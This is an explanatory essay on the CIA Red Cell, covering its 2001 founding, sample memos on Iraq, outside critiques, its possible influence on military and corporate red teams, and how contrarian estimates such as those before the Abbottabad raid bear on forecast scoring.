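# The CIA Red Cell's influence: outside assessments and its legacy for forecasting and AI red-teaming

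## What was the CIA Red Cell, and how have outsiders judged it?

The CIA Red Cell is a small unit of the US Central Intelligence Agency that writes short, deliberately contrarian papers for senior officials. George Tenet, the agency's director at the time, ordered its creation just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is one kind of red team, meaning a group that an organisation asks to challenge its plans, beliefs or defences, often from an adversary's point of view. The "red" goes back to the Cold War and the Soviet Red Army. Armies, companies and developers of artificial intelligence now run red teams too, and how much any of them took from the CIA's is an open question. (The US Navy once had a security-testing unit of the same name. The two are unrelated.)

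Much of what outsiders know about the founding comes from Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. *Foreign Policy* ran an excerpt from his 2015 book *Red Team*, which the blog Isegoria reposts. Around midnight on 12 September, Tenet called in his chief of staff, John Moseman, and Jami Miscik, the CIA's deputy director of intelligence. White House officials were confident that more plots were under way. Tenet wanted a group that would "tell me things that others don't", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, and make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts formed the group the next morning. Tenet chose the name Red Cell because he thought it sounded alluring and conspiratorial.

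The first team had six or seven members. By design, none was a terrorism expert, and only one specialised in the Middle East. The team included junior and senior CIA analysts, a National Security Agency analyst and a CIA case officer. Miscik wanted creative people who could put the existing reports together differently. Paul Frandano, who co-directed the unit for its first four years, told Zenko that Tenet had instructed them to "piss off senior analysts" and said they weren't doing their job if they didn't.

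Those senior analysts mostly wrote mainline analysis, the agency's authoritative account of what is happening and what is likely, such as a country's politics before an election or the odds of some event. The Red Cell wrote alternative analysis, which deliberately tests or departs from the accepted judgment. Its memos ran to three pages. In one, "The View from Usama's Cave", the analysts speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking. The Red Cell's work was broader than devil's advocacy, which means arguing against a favoured view because you were assigned to, whether or not you believe the case. A Red Cell analyst could do that, or could explore an event nobody else had planned for.

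### How a Red Cell memo argues

A standing notice on the first page of the early memos describes them as "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment".

*Iraq: War Termination and Shaping the Peace* (2003), a CIA report dated 15 February, about five weeks before the American-led invasion, illustrates the method. The analysts supposed that Iraqi units might surrender quickly and worked through the problems that would follow, mostly by historical analogy, rather than asking whether the war would go well. The 1991 Gulf War had ended so suddenly that commanders negotiated the ceasefire in a hurry and left gaps for Saddam Hussein to exploit. After the First World War, the old German regime escaped formal responsibility for the defeat, and the "stab-in-the-back" myth troubled the republic that followed. So the analysts advised making Saddam's own surviving officials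 sign the surrender. They also wanted ordinary Iraqi troops to surrender in good order and with some dignity, partly because a new government might need to recruit them. They suggested limiting punitive terms to narrow targets, such as the Special Republican Guard.

That last advice looks sound in hindsight, given that the occupation authority dissolved the entire Iraqi army in May 2003. But the released copy of the memo does not list its readers, so it does not show whether anyone behind that decision had seen or considered it.

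Just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the unit considered what might happen if Saddam agreed to leave, an outcome that few expected. The CIA's *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* (2003) describes several possibilities. Saddam might be stalling, in which case any offer should be non-negotiable, with a deadline and a plane waiting. He might send one of his doubles abroad, or leave and put a trusted surrogate in charge. If he really went, some governments would probably lose interest in disarming his successor, while Kurdish and Shia groups might rise against a weak regime in Baghdad. The memo gives no probabilities, so it can help readers prepare for these outcomes but can't be scored as a forecast.

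A later memo shows the same habit of mind in its subtitle, "Why Counting on Apathy Might Not Be Enough". The paper, dated 11 March 2010, was about how to keep Western Europe behind the NATO war in Afghanistan. The analysts warned against relying on the comfortable assumption that Western European voters did not care enough about the war to obstruct it. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes for *Red Team* recommend the paper to students as a model.

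Both 2003 memos assume that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The exile memo describes Saddam planning a surprise attack with them and warns about who might seize his secret stocks. After the invasion, searchers did not find the programmes that American intelligence had described. The Red Cell was created to challenge consensus, but in these memos it accepted the most consequential consensus of the day. The title of an earlier CIA report, *How Saddam Might Draw Out a WMD-less Fight* (2002), supposes a war without such weapons, though not necessarily an Iraq without them. Another Red Cell paper may have questioned whether Iraq had the weapons, but none of those cited here did.

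Outsiders have seen very few of these memos. Besides the 2010 paper, the CIA's releases include at least ten from the six months before the invasion, nearly all of them about Iraq. Some cover the period after the war, like the CIA's *Occupied Iraq* (2002), and others cover what Saddam might do next, like the CIA's *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (2003) and *If Saddam Escapes His Box* (2003). The report numbers suggest how many are missing. Number 85 is dated 1 October 2002, and Number 107 is dated 13 March 2003. If the analysts counted from one, they finished a numbered report every four or five days in their first year, on top of a separate series of special memoranda. For later years, even the titles are hard to get. In 2021 Jurre van B., in *List of DCI Red cell documents in 2015*, asked the CIA for a list of unclassified Red Cell papers from 2015 and appealed when the agency rejected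 the request.

Every outside assessment of the unit therefore relies on a small, skewed sample, or on what people who worked in or near it were willing to say.

### Zenko's favourable view and its critics

Zenko relied on interviews with more than 200 people, in fields from the military to computer hacking, because he thinks red-teaming is a social activity that nobody can understand from documents alone. At a Council on Foreign Relations event for *Red Team*, he sorted his interviewees' work into three kinds.

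In a simulation, people act out how a plan and its opponents would interact. Zenko watched the New York police rehearse for the city's marathon with 40 or 50 people in a room, including what they would do if a hundred runners suddenly turned dizzy and began vomiting at mile 16. Officers who had guarded the race for years learned that the organisers had alternative finish lines. A vulnerability probe is an attempt to break into or defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Government testers had recently smuggled fake explosives and guns past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The third kind is alternative analysis, which was the Red Cell's work.

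Outsiders can judge some of the three much more easily than others. One produced a simple count, 67 out of 70, and the marathon exercise turned up a definite fact that the police could use. A memo on what Saddam might do in exile produces neither a count nor a usable fact, and evidence that probes work doesn't show that memos do.

Zenko also drew six best practices from the interviews, and he puts three first. The boss must want the red team, or it will get no money, access or readers. The team must be at the right distance from its target, because it absorbs the institution's habits if it is too close and ends up, as one Marine told him, like children at the kids' table if it is too far away. And the organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. The other three are to choose sceptics with enough tact to be heard, to vary the methods, and to red-team often enough to be useful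 without wearing everyone out.

In his saddest case, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly got weapons through airport screening in the 1990s and reported it up the chain of command, but little changed before September 2001.

Zenko thinks well of the Red Cell. At another Council on Foreign Relations event, he said it had "tremendous appeal and traction in the intelligence community", but he gave no count of the memos read or the decisions they changed. His sources were also largely people who red-team for a living. Zenko himself remarks elsewhere that consultants only tell stories of success, and the same caution applies to government units. Matthew Cancian, a former Marine captain then studying for a doctorate in political science, praised the book in a review for the National Defense University's press. Cancian (2017) wrote in *Red Team* that Zenko "does an excellent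 job portraying the value" of a cell of critical thinkers. This praise concerns such cells in general, so it is weak support for the CIA's unit in particular.

Richard Haass, the Council's president, was less persuaded. He had been on the receiving end of the Red Cell's work as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff when the unit began. He doubted that it had much traction, because once a group calls itself a red team, busy officials can dismiss its work as that of gadflies. A challenger without the label might unsettle the bureaucracy more, in a good way. Zenko partly agreed, saying that over time the Red Cell "becomes institutionalized" and people get used to it thinking differently. He added that a provocative memo goes unread if the White House is not already worrying about its subject, and that the CIA had tried timing the papers to the president's schedule and coming diplomatic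 events. That seems sensible, but it means that a unit founded to raise what nobody is thinking about is most likely to be read when it writes about what is already on the calendar.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the agency. Philip Mudd, deputy director for analysis in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center when the first memos circulated, told Zenko that he did not object to them but always asked, "what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early team was "way too masculine and way too white", and that it lacked perspectives from the developing world as a result. Tenet and Miscik had chosen people who were not terrorism specialists, but nearly all of them were CIA insiders, and they were trying to see the world as bin Laden did. Leaving out the experts protects a team from the experts' habits, but not from assumptions that their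 non-expert colleagues share.

Former intelligence officials are still making the case for the unit. In September 2026, Maria Langan Riekhof, Robert Ovelmen and Lincoln Krause published *Navigating a More Uncertain World*, subtitled "Lessons from CIA's Red Cell", in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. They write that the United States can no longer "sit back and wait to be surprised". Ovelmen became co-chief of the Red Cell right after the September 11 attacks and stayed until he retired, and Langan Riekhof spent more than 34 years in American intelligence. Their article is good evidence of what former officials like them valued in the unit, but not of what anyone else got from it.

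### Does dissent need its own office?

In 1974, 27 years before Mudd raised the same question, a senior intelligence officer asked what one could do after a devil's advocate had put forward another position: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" James Marchio, a retired Air Force officer who later evaluated analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, recounts this in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (2023).

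On 4 October 1973, American analysts judged a major war between Israel and its neighbours unlikely, but one began two days later. William Colby, the CIA's director, concluded that the agencies had to build "an automatic challenge" to consensus into their work, and his staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal. General Daniel Graham, one of his deputies, suggested that when estimates passed unanimously year after year, a devil's advocate should write an "artificial" dissent, which the agencies would print as a clearly labelled annex.

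The managers whom the staff interviewed mostly disliked the plan. Some said the role pushes a person to ever more extreme positions because everybody knows it is a performance. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the major estimates, feared "confusing policymakers" with positions that nobody held. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. Others thought that analysts and their supervisors should work out disagreements while drafting. The staff also noticed that the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the ones least likely to have any real effect.

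Richard Shryock, who led the staff's reviews of past failures, answered the charge of confusion by arguing that the challenger's main audience was the analyst. He thought analysts needed someone to nudge them because they suffered from preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus and immersion in the day's reports. He wanted a person who did not share the experts' preconceptions and did not read "every scrap of current intelligence". That description nearly fits the team Miscik assembled in 2001. But the Red Cell also wrote for senior officials, and Carver's worry, and later Mudd's, applies to that work.

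In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate on selected papers where a mistake would have serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby ever ruled on it. Marchio still credits the lessons of the episode with helping to bring about the Red Cell, a small unit set up outside the main producing offices, with the director's backing, after another intelligence failure. The two cases are similar, but he cites no document in which Tenet or Miscik drew on the 1974 file, and two directors facing similar disasters could well have chosen similar remedies independently.

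Three years after the Red Cell began, Warren Fishbein of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center and Gregory Treverton of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, criticized alternative analysis as a whole. In *Rethinking "Alternative Analysis" to Address Transnational Threats* (2004), they called it sporadic at best, and usually a "nice to have" supplement that analysts added at the end. Their deeper objection was to the one-off paper. People remember information that contradicts their expectations less well than information that fits, so a single memo may have little lasting effect. A one-off paper also suits a bounded question, such as what would happen if a particular country got nuclear weapons, better than a shapeless, continuous threat like terrorism.

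Fishbein and Treverton instead wanted a routine, which they called "mindfulness" and borrowed from studies of aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, where crews treat every small failure as a warning about the whole system. Analysts would hold frequent, informal sessions on how they might be wrong. In one example, a surgical team at a New England hospital began discussing the possible causes aloud before settling on one when a patient under anaesthetic had trouble breathing, and its errors fell dramatically. Fishbein and Treverton did not discuss the Red Cell by name. Judging by its report numbers, the unit published too often to be called sporadic, but it was still sending out finished papers, separate from the daily work of the analysts whose judgments it questioned.

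The closest thing to an official outside assessment comes from the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after the Iraq weapons failure. In *Analysis*, chapter eight of its 2005 report, the commission praised an office in the CIA's analytic directorate whose only job was to draft "red cell" pieces, saying it had proved "especially valuable in the context of Libya". The commission gave its reasons only in the classified version, so the public cannot check its judgment.

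A page later, the same commissioners warned against relying on such an office. They wrote that an office that does all the dissenting risks losing credibility over time, which makes it an unattractive place to work, and that it will eventually develop its own biases. They preferred to assign red-team and devil's advocate work case by case and to teach every new analyst to question assumptions. However, their formal recommendation also called for "forming offices dedicated to independent analysis". Congress had already passed a law in 2004 requiring the new Director of National Intelligence to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that alternative analysis was done.

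The commissioners' prediction about credibility fits what Haass and Zenko said ten years later about readers getting used to the label. Expecting every analyst to challenge assumptions has a worse record, at least in the one case where someone checked. Zenko reports that the CIA's inspector general reviewed the work of a counterterrorism analysis group before September 2001, when it had no Red Cell to rely on, and found only one example of alternative analysis. The group's analysts said they "did not have the luxury to do so". Training alone would not have solved that problem. According to Zenko, mainline work absorbed them, and some senior analysts later admitted they had been jealous of the Red Cell's freedoms.

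## Did the Red Cell change how armies and companies use red teams?

Within five years of the Red Cell's founding, Congress had written "red-team analysis" into law, the Army had opened a school for it, and the headquarters running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had its own red team. This timing is weak evidence that the CIA inspired these efforts, because the people behind them were reacting to many of the same disasters and some of their methods were much older than 2001. Better evidence would be a founder who credits the Red Cell, or a feature that is hard to explain unless it was copied from the Red Cell.

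### Congress and Central Command

Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". Another section requires reviewers of finished intelligence to check whether it includes such analysis. The act did not require agencies to create red teams, and an agency could presumably comply by having its ordinary analysts add a page of alternatives. Some accounts overstate the requirement, including a *Foreign Policy* passage, reposted on the blog Red Teams, which claims that every intelligence agency "was mandated to have a Red Team".

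Section 1017 does not mention the CIA's unit either. It notes that people commonly called alternative analysis "red-team analysis", so the term was already familiar in Washington. The Red Cell may have helped make it familiar, but the text doesn't show that it did.

Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, is a more promising case. According to the same *Foreign Policy* passage, it set up a red team in April 2006 after an order from Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense. The team's charter was to offer alternative viewpoints, challenge common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences, which sounds a lot like the Red Cell. On a 2016 conference call for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko said that the secretaries of defense he had interviewed "loved the Red Cell". He did not say whether Rumsfeld was one of them, or whether the Red Cell influenced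 the order.

The two teams did different work, though. The Red Cell's 12 or 13 analysts stayed about two years, mostly chose their own subjects and wrote about the outside world, while Central Command's team examined the command's own plans. Alexandra Gerber, who served on the Central Command team in 2012 and 2013, calls the job "an internal audit of thought" in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026). Gerber traces military red-teaming to the planning failures in Iraq, where planners overestimated the Iraqi security forces and did not foresee how purging Saddam's party could feed an insurgency. Gerber mentions older traditions of war-gaming and devil's advocacy, but not the Red Cell.

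### The Army's school at Fort Leavenworth

The Army's school also grew out of the war in Iraq. It was officially the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, but soldiers called it Red Team University. Most accounts date its opening at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to 2004, although the school's handbook gives 2005 and the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. Its first class of red team leaders graduated in May 2006 (Richmeier, 2006).

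The school's account, UFMCS (2019), credits a task force on intelligence that worked for the Army's chief of staff. Bryce Hoffman, a business author who took the course in 2015, gives more detail in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). A lessons-learned team at the Pentagon concluded that the military had failed to challenge its assumptions, ignored evidence that did not fit them, and grown arrogant from past success. One of Hoffman's instructors, the retired colonel Kevin Benson, had planned the invasion of Iraq.

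The *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009) quotes General Peter Schoomaker, the chief of staff, as wanting the Army to "escape the gravitational pull of western military thought". Hoffman thinks the school's odd name was meant to hide its purpose from adversaries. If so, the name was still fairly accurate, because understanding foreign cultures was one of the four main subjects.

*Red Team U. creates critical thinkers* (Milburn, 2007) describes an older model from the Second World War, when the British commander Bernard Montgomery had junior officers study his German opponent, Erwin Rommel, and then assess the Allies' plans. Neither Hoffman nor Gerber credits the Red Cell with inspiring the school.

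The course that Milburn described lasted 18 weeks and had just produced eleven graduates. By 2015 it took about three months, and the readings ranged from Clausewitz to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Graduates received a code on their personnel records and could then join a planning staff to challenge its plans. The Marine Corps and Special Operations Command each assigned a lieutenant colonel to teach there, according to the Small Wars Journal. The Army wanted to spread its challengers among the people writing the plans, whereas the CIA had put them in one office.

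UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, now in its ninth version, contains nearly fifty techniques. One of them, "5 Will Get You 25", is a way to get honest answers from people who are afraid of their boss. The leader asks a question, such as what the biggest threat to a plan is, and everyone writes an answer on an unsigned card. The leader shuffles the cards and deals them out. Each person rates the answer they receive from 1 to 5 on the back of the card, without looking at earlier scores, and passes it on. After five rounds, each card has a total of up to 25, and the group discusses the three to five highest-scoring answers. Zenko, who has run the exercise, says the youngest and least senior person has the best ideas "almost every time", but he gives no figures.

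"4 Ways of Seeing" is for understanding an opponent. The team draws a two-by-two grid and fills in how X sees X, how X sees Y, how Y sees X and how Y sees Y, then looks for misunderstandings. Lex Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, applies it to the Normandy landings. How the Germans saw the Allies mattered most. They were ready to believe that an army under George Patton would land at the Pas-de-Calais, so the Allies invented one, and German troops stayed there to meet it. Oren uses the grid to explain this success in hindsight, since nobody had it in 1944.

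In "5 Whys", the team keeps asking why until it reaches a root cause. For example, a robot stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because the bearings locked, and the bearings locked because they lacked oil. The pump wasn't moving enough oil because metal shavings had clogged it. The shavings got in because the pump had no filter, so replacing the fuse would not have fixed the underlying problem.

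The school took that last method from Taiichi Ohno, a Toyota executive, and the card exercise from the book *The Surprising Power of Liberating Structures*. The school invented the grid itself. But several other entries, including "Key Assumptions Check" and "Team A / Team B Analysis", have the same names as techniques in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA training manual for analysts. So the Army probably borrowed from the methods the CIA teaches its analysts rather than from the Red Cell.

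### How the services lost interest

In 2010 General James Amos, the head of the Marine Corps, tried to introduce red teams in the Corps. According to Zenko, many senior officers resisted because they did not want to give up posts for red-teamers or send their people away to school. The Marines opened a red team school at Quantico, Virginia, but Hoffman wrote in 2020 that they had closed it a couple of years earlier.

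The Army followed when Mark French, the director at Fort Leavenworth, announced that it would stop funding the school on 1 October 2021 and spend the $2.5 million on other priorities. Hoffman blamed the Trump administration, partly for diverting Pentagon money to a border wall. Coffee or Die Magazine points to a broader change, in which the Army had just shut two other organisations that grew out of the recent wars, the Asymmetric Warfare Group and the Rapid Equipping Force, as it shifted its attention to Russia and China. That explanation seems likelier, because the Army had promoted red-teaming as a lesson of Iraq and Afghanistan and was losing interest in those lessons.

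The school closed despite official support for red teams. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended them in a 2016 doctrine note as "a check against complacency and surprise", as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. Gerber writes that the Army named no successor to the school, and that many commands kept the "red cells" that play the enemy but dropped the teams that questioned the command's own reasoning.

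### War games for companies

Zenko's main business example is a drug company about to lose a patent. Once the patent expires, other firms can sell cheap copies, and the company needs to know how those firms, regulators and loyal customers will behave. Its own strategists can model this, but Zenko says they miss a lot because they can't put themselves in anyone else's place. So the company hires outside war-gamers.

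In a typical game, the outsiders divide the managers into teams and have most of them play someone other than their own company. One team plays the company and announces a plan, such as cutting a product's price before its patent runs out. The team playing a rival might bring its copy of the product to market sooner, and the team playing the regulator might object to the company's tactics. The company's team then responds, and the game continues for several rounds. Afterwards the group discusses which moves nobody had expected.

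Zenko says these games lead to a "really demonstrable different outcome", but he doesn't show that they do. He also warns that consultants tell only their success stories, which is a good reason to doubt the claim. A company that paid for a useless game has little reason to publicise it, and a company that did well afterwards can't know how it would have done without the game. Zenko classes both the games and the Red Cell as alternative analysis, but that doesn't show that one came from the other.

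Companies did not need the CIA to teach them war-gaming, which Brett McKay's podcast interview with Hoffman, *Assault Your Assumptions Through Red Teaming* (2019), traces back to Prussian officers in the nineteenth century. Security testing also predates the CIA's Red Cell, since a Navy unit of the same name was staging mock attacks on American bases in the mid-1980s.

Hoffman is the best-documented link between the military and business. He writes that he was the only civilian from outside government to graduate from the Red Team Leaders Course. He drew on the course for a 2017 book for executives, *Red Teaming*, and now trains companies. His team found the Army's formal method too rigid, simplified it for individuals and small groups, and has since sold training back to parts of the military, including Strategic Command. The U.S. Fire Administration's *2023 EFO Symposium Red Team Thinking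 Workbook* (2023) shows that the method has also reached the fire service. This is good evidence that Fort Leavenworth influenced civilians. Hoffman mentions the CIA only in passing, as one of several agencies whose red teams presidents came to value, so any influence from the Red Cell was at most indirect.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, comes closest to openly imitating the CIA Red Cell. In its project *The Red Cell*, scholars write policy memos that challenge prevailing beliefs about American foreign policy. The project shares the CIA unit's name, its short format and much of its purpose. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, although the project's description does not credit the CIA and "red cell" is also a general military term.

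### Two recent calls for more red teams

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Brett Goldstein want permanent, independent red teams throughout national security. Their seven recommendations in *Shattering the Echo Chamber* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2025) include a dedicated budget, direct access to senior leaders, and a rule that leaders must act on a red team's findings or explain why not. The paper cites the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* but not the Red Cell.

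As evidence, they cite four failures in which they argue a red team could have exposed the mistake: the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the 2008 financial crisis, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. They don't examine any case in which a red team existed, so they can't show how often one helps. Zenko is more careful about General Motors, which had no red team when its engineers played down a deadly fault in ignition switches. He says a red team might or might not have found the problem.

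Iraq is an especially awkward example, because the Red Cell already existed and assumed in at least two memos that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. More authority, which Nakasone and Goldstein would presumably say it needed, would not have helped a team that shared the mistaken belief. They also want red-teamers to be subject experts, the opposite of how Tenet and Miscik chose theirs. Nakasone and Goldstein propose measuring success partly by the number of recommendations that leaders adopt, which would reward a red team for telling leaders what they were already willing to hear.

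Oren, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel writing in the Army War College's journal, is more concerned with ordinary units. He wants the Army to restore formal training and have trained red-teamers at every level down to the battalion, which has about 600 soldiers. The red-teamers would do the job as an extra duty, so the Army would not need to add posts. He found that the whole Army, including the National Guard and Reserve, had only 235 red team positions as of September 2024.

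Oren also counts how often planning manuals mention red teaming. The Army's manual mentions it ten times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. But the Marines closed their school before the Army did, so the count is a poor guide to what a service does. The rest of his evidence is historical examples and two interviews. In one interview, a retired general credits red-team analysis for the success of the 1989 invasion of Panama, 15 years before the school opened. If that is right, it is evidence that red teaming has older roots. Oren takes his definition of red teaming from Zenko's book but does not discuss the Red Cell.

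### When a warning changes nothing

In 2013 Central Command's planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Gerber and the rest of the red team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners accepted that the team's scenarios were possible but never worked them into the plans. Nobody had ordered them to write alternatives or required them to show any to the decision-maker, and they had no incentive to complicate their work.

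Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to write down why they rejected them. The proposal follows a 2015 directive that, as Gerber describes it, requires intelligence analysts to present credible alternatives and record why they set them aside. Gerber's proposal resembles the Vanderbilt rule and at least addresses something that went wrong in a real red team.

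Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of October 1973, which also prompted Colby's proposal at the CIA. The office still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023. Nakasone and Goldstein use the 2023 attack to argue for red teams without mentioning that Israel already had one.

The office did not prevent the surprise, but the lesson depends on what it had told commanders beforehand. If it warned them and they did nothing, Israel had the same problem as Central Command, and requiring them to respond might have helped. That requirement would have made no difference if the office shared the prevailing view of Hamas. We also can't tell from the attack how many smaller mistakes the office caught over the previous fifty years.

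Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel who spent more than 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, blames both Hamas's deception and Israel's overconfidence. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that deception succeeds when it reinforces what the victim already believes. A devil's advocate, whose job is to doubt what everyone else believes, is in principle a good defence against that, but usually works from the same intelligence reports, which a good deception will also have shaped.

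## Does contrarian analysis make forecasts better?

In the spring of 2011 American officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The sceptics gave probabilities, which the Red Cell's memo on Saddam's exile never did. At a White House meeting in March, the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden gave odds as high as 95 percent, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Most people said about 80, and a few said 40 or even 30. President Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50-50. He sent in Navy SEALs anyway, and on 2 May they found bin Laden there and killed him.

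### Who gave the low estimate?

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, took these figures from journalists' books about the raid. They attribute the lowest to a "Red Team" with orders to play devil's advocate. Friedman called it a CIA red team in a WUSF radio interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*. The Guardian Nigeria's *Ex CIA chief Brennan on getting Bin Laden* also reports that a red team estimated 40 percent, while a senior CIA expert estimated 70 percent.

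Bob Woodward of the Washington Post instead attributed the 40 percent estimate to Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, an agency separate from the CIA. The emptywheel blog post *WH Stenographer Obama Took Big Risk* (2011) quotes the passage. Teaching notes from the Council on Foreign Relations credit the Red Cell with alternative analyses before the raid and call them a success, but give no figure.

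The journalist Peter Bergen describes another group in WAMC's *The Manhunt to Capture Osama bin Laden* (2012). The CIA gathered people who had never worked on the case and asked them to argue that bin Laden wasn't in the compound. One of them put the chance that he was there at 40 percent and another at 50 to 60 percent. The group did this in the last week before the raid, so it can't have produced the low figures from March.

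Several people probably arrived at roughly 40 percent at different times. A HuffPost review of Bergen's book mentions red team "assessments," in the plural, by analysts from other agencies, and Time's *How It Went Down* counts 40 intelligence reviews between August 2010 and April 2011. None of these accounts gives an estimate from the Red Cell, so the raid isn't evidence for or against the Red Cell's forecasting.

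### From a range to a single number

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's confusion was avoidable, because any range of probabilities implies a single one. Suppose 40 percent of the marbles in one urn are red, and 80 percent in another that looks identical. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, your chance of red is the average, 60 percent. If you bet as though it were lower, you are treating the 40 percent urn as the likelier pick, and you have no reason to. Finding the higher estimate twice as credible is like adding a second 80 percent urn, which raises the chance to 67 percent.

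The same arithmetic applies to advisers' estimates. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, well above Obama's 50 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the low estimates too much weight, as people often do when the odds are unclear.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start with a 5 percent chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and goes to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes to 40. Someone who knew both facts should presumably go above 40 percent, rather than to the average of 35. This problem mattered less in the Abbottabad debate, since Morell said everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

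Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount an estimate from people ordered to be sceptical, because the orders bias it downward. Without the red team's 40 percent, the other three estimates average 78 percent, so counting it equally lowers the average by almost ten points. But Friedman and Zeckhauser also doubt the 95 percent estimate, because the team leader may have been too close to the evidence or trying to push the president into acting. Without either extreme, the average is 70 percent, almost the same as with all four. A biased estimate distorts the average less when another is biased in the opposite direction.

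Bergen's account complicates the case for discounting the newcomers' estimates. They had the same assignment but gave different numbers, which suggests that at least some of them argued the assigned case and then gave their own views. A newcomer's sincere estimate of 40 percent deserves more weight than a 40 percent given as part of the assigned role, so the president would have needed to know which he was getting.

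Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to stop using "confidence" to blur an estimate and instead use it to describe how far the estimate might move as new information comes in, which they call its responsiveness. Two briefings could both put bin Laden's presence at 70 percent. In the first, analysts have exhausted their sources and expect their estimate a month from now to be 60, 70 or 80 percent, each equally likely. In the second, they have a 35 percent chance of learning for certain that he is there, a 15 percent chance of learning that he isn't, and a 50 percent chance that their estimate won't change. Both work out to 70 percent on average, but only the second gives the president a good reason to wait.

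On the radio, Friedman described the briefing he would have given. He would have put the probability at 65 percent, with personal estimates running from 40 to 95, and said that after nine months of watching and some 40 reviews, "this is probably the best we're going to do". Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst on the same programme, objected that a figure like 67 percent sounds far more precise than the analysts' knowledge. This is a fair worry about readers, but words can be too vague. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an event analysts call "remote" could have a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

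### Why one raid can't settle it

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate such forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, so someone who gave that a 40 percent chance would score (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36.

| Forecast | Score if he was there | Score if he wasn't |
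|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 69 percent | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 95 percent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The team leader's easy win doesn't make 95 percent the better judgment of the evidence. Suppose evidence of this quality is right 60 percent of the time. Over many cases, someone who always said 95 percent would have an average score of 0.36, while someone who always said 40 percent would average 0.28. The sceptic would be the better forecaster despite scoring worse in six cases out of ten. The 95 percent forecaster does better over the long run only if such evidence is right more than 67.5 percent of the time, and we can't tell from a single raid whether it is.

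Many cases would also show how well calibrated the forecasters are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 40 percent chance, about forty should happen.

Even a long forecasting record can mislead if the questions differ in difficulty. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a weather forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, with one on Mount Washington, where the weather is among the least predictable in the world. The Atacama forecaster will nearly always score better, regardless of skill. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore compare people only with colleagues who judged the same question using similar information. By that standard, Obama's 50-50 estimate counts slightly against him, although they stress that a few cases aren't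 enough to separate skill from luck.

They also say that the comparison could justifiably leave out the red team, because its view was deliberately sceptical and so not a genuine opinion. That seems right. But if a devil's advocate's estimate doesn't express a belief, nobody can score it fairly, and the devil's advocate can't build a track record. Any benefit has to appear in the forecasts other people make after hearing the objections. Researchers have tested whether it does, though not often.

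### Tests of the methods

The CIA and its sister agencies teach contrarian work as one of several structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods that make analysts' assumptions and reasoning explicit. The agencies adopted these techniques widely after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. For the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and specialists in 2014. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

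Artner and colleagues then read 63 finished intelligence papers. The sample was made up of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013, and 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates of all the agencies. Only 18 of the 63 visibly used a technique, most often a set of alternative scenarios. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes. The rest tended to predict one future in which current trends continued, though many were still expert and useful.

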